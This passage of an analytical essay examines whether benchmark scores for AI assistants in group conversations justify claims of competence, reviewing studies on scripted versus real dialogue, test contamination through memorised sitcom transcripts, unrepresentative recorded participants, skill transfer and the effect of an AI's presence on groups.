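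1. The test conversations resemble the ones the assistant will join.
2. The model has not already met the answers.
3. The people in the recordings represent the people who will use the assistant.
4. Skill at labelling conversations carries over to acting in them, and the separate skills combine.
5. The assistant's presence does not change how the group behaves.

The inference also requires the labels to be correct, which is doubtful for emotion because annotators often disagree. If one of these premises fails, the assistant may still be competent, but its scores give the company less reason to think so.

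### Premise 1: the test conversations resemble real ones

In *Television dialogue and natural conversation*, Quaglio compared transcripts of *Friends*, the source of many of these tests, with recorded American conversations and found that they share the core linguistic features of face-to-face talk. Tagliamonte and Roberts (2005) counted the show's intensifiers, words such as "really" and "so" that strengthen what follows. The characters used them at almost the same rate as people in studies of contemporary English, and "really", "very" and "so" were the most common in both. This supports using the show to test emotion recognition, since intensifiers often convey emotion.

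Realistic sentences can still come in an unrealistic order. In DraDDP, the *Friends* corpus with discourse labels, characters respond to the line just before far more often than people do in Settlers of Catan chats. A model can therefore follow the sitcom by assuming that each line responds to the previous one, but that assumption would often be wrong in Mara's chat.

Acting also makes feelings easier to recognise. *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) compares scripted lines that actors delivered at low and high emotional intensity. Listeners identified the intended emotion in 50% of the low-intensity lines and 69% of the high-intensity ones. Improvised lines fell between the two in difficulty. The recordings are not group conversations, but the results suggest that a score on strongly acted scenes will overstate how well a system reads people who are restraining their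 feelings.

Unscripted recordings avoid this problem but have others. Iwata and colleagues studied Japanese discussions between people who know one another, mostly students, but the researchers chose the topics and gave everyone a clip-on microphone and a camera facing them. Meetings that would have happened anyway are more natural, though they may be very different from the user's own. In the collection by Kamoi and colleagues, public parliamentary committee meetings average 18.5 participants and 66 tokens (words or pieces of words) per turn, while a set of product-design meetings averages four participants and eight tokens per turn.

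The team used that collection to compare human and synthetic conversations in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*. At each of 300 points in real meetings and debates, they gave a language model the previous 30 turns, a summary of what came before, and a description of the participants and their goals. The model then wrote the next 30 turns for everyone. An LLM judge, o4-mini, scored both the generated turns and the real ones from 1 to 10 for consistency and collaborativeness. It also counted ten kinds of behaviour, including misunderstandings, interruptions, evasive answers and going off topic. The table gives the scores when the models wrote one turn at a time.

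| Who wrote the next 30 turns | Consistency | Collaborativeness |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1, plain instructions | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5.1, plain instructions | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 4, plain instructions | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4.1, told to include the ten behaviours | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.1, told to include the ten behaviours | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4, told to include the ten behaviours | 1.5 | 1.4 |
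| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on human conversations | 5.3 | 5.7 |

With plain instructions, the simulated people were far more orderly than real ones. The second set of instructions listed the ten behaviours and asked for them only as often as they occurred in the earlier turns, but GPT-4.1 and Opus 4 badly overdid them. GPT-5.1 came closer to the human scores, partly by having its characters repeatedly misunderstand one another.

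The fine-tuned model in the last row of the table matches the human overall score, but the counts of individual behaviours show that it produced too much repetition. In one stretch, the participants do little but agree: "Exactly", "Yeah, that makes sense", "That's right", "Alright", "Okay". An overall score can therefore match the human one even when the conversation is plainly wrong.

Some details weaken the comparison. The models date from 2025, and all the conversations are in English and come from professional settings. A language model removed hesitations and needless repetitions from some of the human transcripts. The judge is also biased. In a check on 1,080 turns, it found 42 with unclear intent where human annotators found about 10, and 12 interruptions where they found about 33. But its overall scores agreed with people's about as well as people's agreed with one another, and a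 gap between 5 and 9 is too large for the judge's biases alone to explain.

*GroupMemBench* reports the opposite result for its synthetic workplace chats. GPT-5 rated them on six qualities, including naturalness, coherence and engagingness, and they matched a month of the team's real group chats on most of these. However, GPT-5 also wrote the messages, and overall ratings like these missed the fine-tuned model's repetition. The program that generates the chats plans disagreements and mistakes in advance, which may make them more lifelike than chats generated from plain instructions. Counting the ten behaviours in the synthetic and real chats would test this better.

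The best defense of scripts is that they supply emotions that are hard to record. According to *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026), neutral or weakly expressed emotion dominates speech recorded under natural conditions. *Fuzzy Fingerprinting Encoder Pre-trained Language Models for Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) reports that fear makes up 2.6% of MELD and 0.1% of DailyDialog, a set of everyday dialogues written for English learners. MELD therefore has about 350 fearful lines, while DailyDialog, which is more than seven times as large, probably has fewer than 200. At DailyDialog's rate, researchers would have to label at least 175,000 utterances to get as many fearful lines as MELD has. The 110 hours of meetings in TIDES contain about 76,000 utterances.

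Having enough fearful lines is useful only if fear in a sitcom sounds like fear elsewhere. Jing and colleagues trained four speech models on MELD's original labels and tested them on RAVDESS, a set of acted recordings with seven emotions. The models were right 17% to 23% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. On IEMOCAP with four emotions, they reached 38% to 46%, compared with 31% for always answering "neutral". MELD's badly cut clips must explain some of this poor performance. Ben Khalifa and colleagues describe a similar weakness in language models fine-tuned with scene descriptions or character details, which struggle on datasets that lack them. Testing on scripted dialogue is a reasonable way to find out whether a system can detect fear at all, but it is poor evidence of how often the system will do so in a meeting.

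### Premise 2: the model has not already met the answers

Fan transcripts of *Friends* are public, as are the labels of datasets such as MELD, which is drawn from the show. A model trained on them could answer test questions from memory, which it can't do in a new conversation.

*Beyond Math* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2024) measured this by changing the characters' names. In one task, a model reads television dialogue without speaker labels and identifies who is speaking. GPT-4o's accuracy was 78.2% with the original names in the dialogue and 32.0% with names from another culture (Sheldon, for example, became Jie Zhang). Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3 each lost about 30 percentage points. The new names didn't make the items unsolvable, since the accuracy of three human volunteers changed by at most 2.2 points.

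But this kind of knowledge helps with guessing who is speaking, and a devoted fan would do well at that too. Questions about what happens in a scene depend less on such knowledge. On FriendsQA, a set of questions about *Friends* dialogue, the same change of names lowered accuracy by 5.7 points for GPT-4o and by about 3 for the other two models.

*GroupChat-Bench* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests memory over much longer stretches of *Friends*, *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*. The model reads five seasons scene by scene, with all the characters renamed by default, and answers multiple-choice questions with five options, including "I don't know". In the current version, three open models that saw no dialogue answered 21% to 29% of the *Friends* questions correctly and up to 32% of those about *The Office*, compared with 20% for guessing. The models may have recognised the plots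 despite the new names, or the right option may sometimes just sound the most plausible in the half of the questions that come from fan quizzes.

When the models could search the dialogue, restoring the original names raised accuracy on *Friends* by 1.2 to 4.3 points, depending on the memory system. Swapping names between characters, such as Joey and Monica, lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 3.2 points compared with the new names. A model that relies on prior knowledge of the show does worse after the swap because that knowledge no longer matches the names. The swap could also confuse a reader who has never seen the show, because "he" may now refer to Monica. Both effects are small compared with the differences between weak and strong systems.

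These tests used older or smaller models, which may have memorized less than the best current ones. *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 answered 39% to 41% of the questions correctly when given only a film's title and year, against 25% for guessing. They did better on commonly discussed topics such as symbolism than on particular shots. The researchers then selected questions so that the three models' accuracy without the film fell to about 25%. A later model that has memorized more would need a new selection.

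None of these experiments used emotion labels, so they don't show how much memory contributes to a score on MELD. There is some indirect evidence that models have not memorised the labels themselves. When GPT-4o relabelled MELD for Jing and colleagues, it matched only about half of the original test labels, and a model that remembered them would have matched nearly all.

It is harder to rule out that a model scores well because it remembers the story. GPT-4o also had to judge, without hearing the clips, whether the speaker's pitch was low, medium or high. It was right 55% of the time on the test set, compared with about 40% for always answering "medium". It may have recalled the scenes, or it may have guessed from the words that an excited speaker would have a high voice. Researchers could find out by giving MELD's scenes new names and settings, checking that people still choose the same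 emotions, and comparing a model's scores on the two versions. Memory shouldn't help an assistant in Mara's chat, so its score on the altered version would be the relevant one.

### Premise 3: the people recorded represent the users

The recordings in MultiMediate, the engagement competition, cover nine languages, but the 195 sessions are spread unevenly across them. The table from Funk and colleagues, rearranged by language, shows the distribution.

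| Language and setting | Sessions |
|---|---|
| English, pairs of children or a child and a robot | 56 |
| Japanese, two adults | 33 |
| English, two adults | 32 |
| Chinese, two adults | 18 |
| French, two adults | 17 |
| German, two adults | 15 |
| German, groups of adults | 12 |
| Indonesian, two adults | 4 |
| Spanish, two adults | 4 |
| Italian, two adults | 2 |
| Arabic, two adults | 2 |

Two conversations can't represent Arabic speakers, and this competition has no group recordings in Arabic or Spanish. The only adults recorded in groups are German, and the children speak only English. Outside this competition, the Japanese and Korean group recordings are mostly of students, as are many of the English ones, because students are the easiest people for university researchers to recruit.

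Consent explains part of this pattern. Kim and colleagues write that they would ideally have used company chat channels or workplace meetings, but such data raises privacy and consent problems, and companies usually treat it as their property. They used television scripts instead, although the scripts lack typos, emojis and quick reactions that arrive at odd times.

The larger the group, the harder it is to get everyone's consent. If each person independently agrees with a probability of 80%, everyone in a group of four will agree 41% of the time, in a group of eight 17%, and in a group of twenty about 1%. People's decisions are not independent, but unanimous consent still gets harder as groups grow, which may be one reason so many corpora have three or four people per conversation. Groups with a serious quarrel are also the least likely to let strangers study their chat, so the recordings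 will tend to lack the moments when an assistant could do the most harm.

Permission to record doesn't always include permission to share. Mahajan and Shaikh list a corpus of conversations in places such as hair salons and restaurants that is no longer openly available, and others that researchers have to pay for. Sharing recordings of children is harder still. For the play sessions in PInSoRo, Funk and colleagues release only features such as gaze direction, body position, voice measurements and numerical encodings of what the children said, without video or transcripts. This protects the children, but other researchers can't watch a session to check a doubtful label, as Guo and colleagues did with MELD's clips, or apply a better video model to the recordings when one appears.

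Some abilities carry over between languages, at least in two-person conversations. NUDT_LDM-AF, one of the 2026 teams, had a concordance correlation (CCC) of 0.80 on conversations in Indonesian, Spanish, Italian and Arabic, although the competition supplied no training conversations in those languages. This was almost as high as its 0.82 on the English, French and German conversations. It scored only 0.60 on the Japanese and Chinese conversations, even though the organisers supplied training data for these.

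One explanation is that engagement looks different in Japan and China, and another is that the recordings or the raters differed, since researchers in Japan made that part of the corpus. The good result for the four unseen languages also rests on only twelve conversations. It supports the view that signs of engagement, such as an eager voice, are not tied to one language. It is weaker evidence that a model can read a group in which seniority decides who may interrupt whom, because conversations between two strangers about a hobby don't test that.

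A company can check this premise more easily than the others. It can record a few consenting groups of its own customers, have them label the conversations, and see how far the assistant's scores fall.

### Premise 4: labelling carries over to acting, and the skills combine

A labelling score may not even show that a system follows the conversation. On MELD, the system built by Jeong and Nyamathi scored as well without the earlier lines as with them. Without those lines, it could not have used Jonas's question about the present to interpret Priya's "I did it last time", and its overall score would not show this.

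Sapkota and colleagues conclude that recent advances have improved the individual components of a group agent, but that combining them into a working agent remains an open challenge. Their tables also show that three different systems achieve the best results for choosing an addressee, separating threads and parsing discourse, and no one has shown that a single agent can do all three at those levels.

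Good scores on separate skills are compatible with a wide range of combined performance. When Tom comes back from his call, an assistant has to register that he was outside when Mara announced the change of restaurant, realise that nobody has told him since, find a suitable moment, and tell him without making Mara look careless. Suppose it gets each step right 85% of the time, and so scores 85% on a separate test of each. With those same four scores, it will get all four steps right 52% of the time if the errors are independent (0.85⁴), 40% if no two errors ever fall on the same occasion, and 85% if the errors always occur together.

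Individual studies suggest that good results on one measure often carry over only weakly to others. In PITCH, Wang and colleagues found that models could find a good moment for a remark in a finished chat but not in a live one. In TIDES, the model that was better at predicting the next speaker wrote lines that outsiders liked less. The GUIDE study of AI facilitators comes closest to comparing a test score with live success. The LLM judge preferred the learned rules, but live participants did not rate their discussions as more productive under them.

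Two facilitators are too few to show whether the judge's scores predict success in general. To test this, researchers would have to run a range of systems through the same benchmark, place each in live groups, and correlate the two sets of results. With ten systems, an observed correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.86. GUIDE used roughly 150 groups for each facilitator, and some of the differences were still inconclusive. Testing ten systems at that scale would take 1,500 groups of three, or 4,500 people, which helps explain why researchers usually run only the benchmark.

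Defenders of the premise can point out that these worries apply more to older systems than to current ones. When separate programs detect the emotion, find the addressee and write the reply, an improvement in one may never reach the others. A single large language model does all three, so whatever it has learned about reading Priya is available when it answers her. That is a good reason to expect some carry-over, but not enough to assume it, because even a single model can be good at one task without being good at another, as SocialOmni found for identifying speakers and judging when to speak.

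### Premise 5: the assistant's presence does not change the group

Almost all the test conversations were among people only. A 2021 survey by Mahajan and Shaikh listed just two group corpora with a machine among the speakers, both from military training, though it covered only English corpora with text and may have missed some. In the Mission Rehearsal Exercise (MRE) corpus, which has about 2,000 utterances and 55 speakers, a trainee plays a lieutenant on a peacekeeping mission and talks with virtual characters. In SASO-EN, a person plays a captain who has to persuade a doctor and a mayor to move a clinic to a safer place. In both, one person talks with several virtual characters, whereas in Mara's chat one machine would join four friends.

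Researchers have since put machines into more groups, though the settings are still few:

| Source | People | Machine's part |
|---|---|---|
| MRE, 2004 | one trainee at a time | virtual characters on a mission |
| SASO-EN, 2008 | one person at a time | a doctor and a mayor |
| Zhang's thesis, 2023 | elderly people, in 43 videos | a robot that talks with them |
| Jarvis, 2026 | 23 participants in 14 video meetings | an assistant that corrects facts |
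| GUIDE, 2026 | 894 people in 298 text chats | a facilitator |

None of these is a long-standing group of friends or colleagues that kept the machine for months. The machine's effect might change over that time, as people learned to trust it, ignore it or talk around it.

The studies give some reason to think that a machine alters the conversation. In GUIDE, people reported less friction and anger with one facilitator than with the other, so the machine's behavior probably affected how they felt about one another. In the Jarvis meetings, participants seldom corrected the researcher's deliberate mistakes. They may have stopped checking because they knew Jarvis would, or they might have corrected no more without it. The study had no meetings without Jarvis, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

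Synthetic conversations can easily include a machine, but researchers have to decide how people react to it. Nama and colleagues had a model write the discussions for When2Speak and chose the reactions from a fixed list: someone asks the agent a follow-up question, someone disputes what it said and gets a fuller explanation, the group agrees and carries on, or the group disagrees and moves on. The list leaves out people who go quiet, make fun of the agent or resent it for taking sides. The comparison by Kamoi and colleagues suggests that simulated people will also be more cooperative than real ones unless researchers push them to misbehave. An assistant that practises on such groups will look more skilful than it is, because it will rarely have to deal with someone who ignores the question.

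The premise that a machine doesn't change how a group behaves is safest for programs that only listen. A silent meeting transcriber has fewer ways to influence the discussion, although people may choose their words more carefully when they know they are being recorded. The premise doesn't suit a facilitator program, which a company buys in order to change the group's behavior. Researchers can avoid relying on the premise by randomly assigning groups to work with or without the machine and comparing the results.

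### Benchmarks as diagnostic tools

Many people who build benchmarks would reply that their tests check one part of a system's ability and were never meant to certify competence. Kim and colleagues state that nobody has tested whether results on their television scripts apply to natural group chats.

The defence is strongest for tests that look artificial. *SocialMemBench* (2026) uses synthetic chats among friends, families and hobby groups to test memory, and describes this as "not a shortcut but a methodological choice". Because the researchers write the chats, they can plant a difficulty at a known place and control how openly the text states the answer. One question asks what a member's reply revealed about her real opinion when the organiser was settling the numbers for an event. Another asks about someone who has since left the group. Researchers using real chats might wait months for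 such a case, and then have to guess at the right answer. The chats don't have to be typical to test memory in these cases.

Diagnosis also needs fewer of the five premises than certification does. If a developer changes one component and the score on the same test rises by ten points, the developer can conclude that the change helped on this kind of item, because the test's artificial style and narrow choice of speakers affected both versions. This holds provided that the new version did not learn the answers in training. Failures are also informative. An assistant that can't work out what Tom missed when a tidy transcript marks his exit and return is unlikely to manage it from a noisy recording. But a low score needs inspection too, since a disputed label or a badly cut clip can cause a failure unrelated to the model.

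This defence covers the benchmark but not every conclusion people draw from it. In the same paper, Kim and colleagues call the transfer to real chats untested and say they expect the main challenges to carry over. That is a reasonable guess for researchers planning their next experiment. A company that tells its customers that an assistant understands their team relies on the same guess, and the customers have no way of knowing that.
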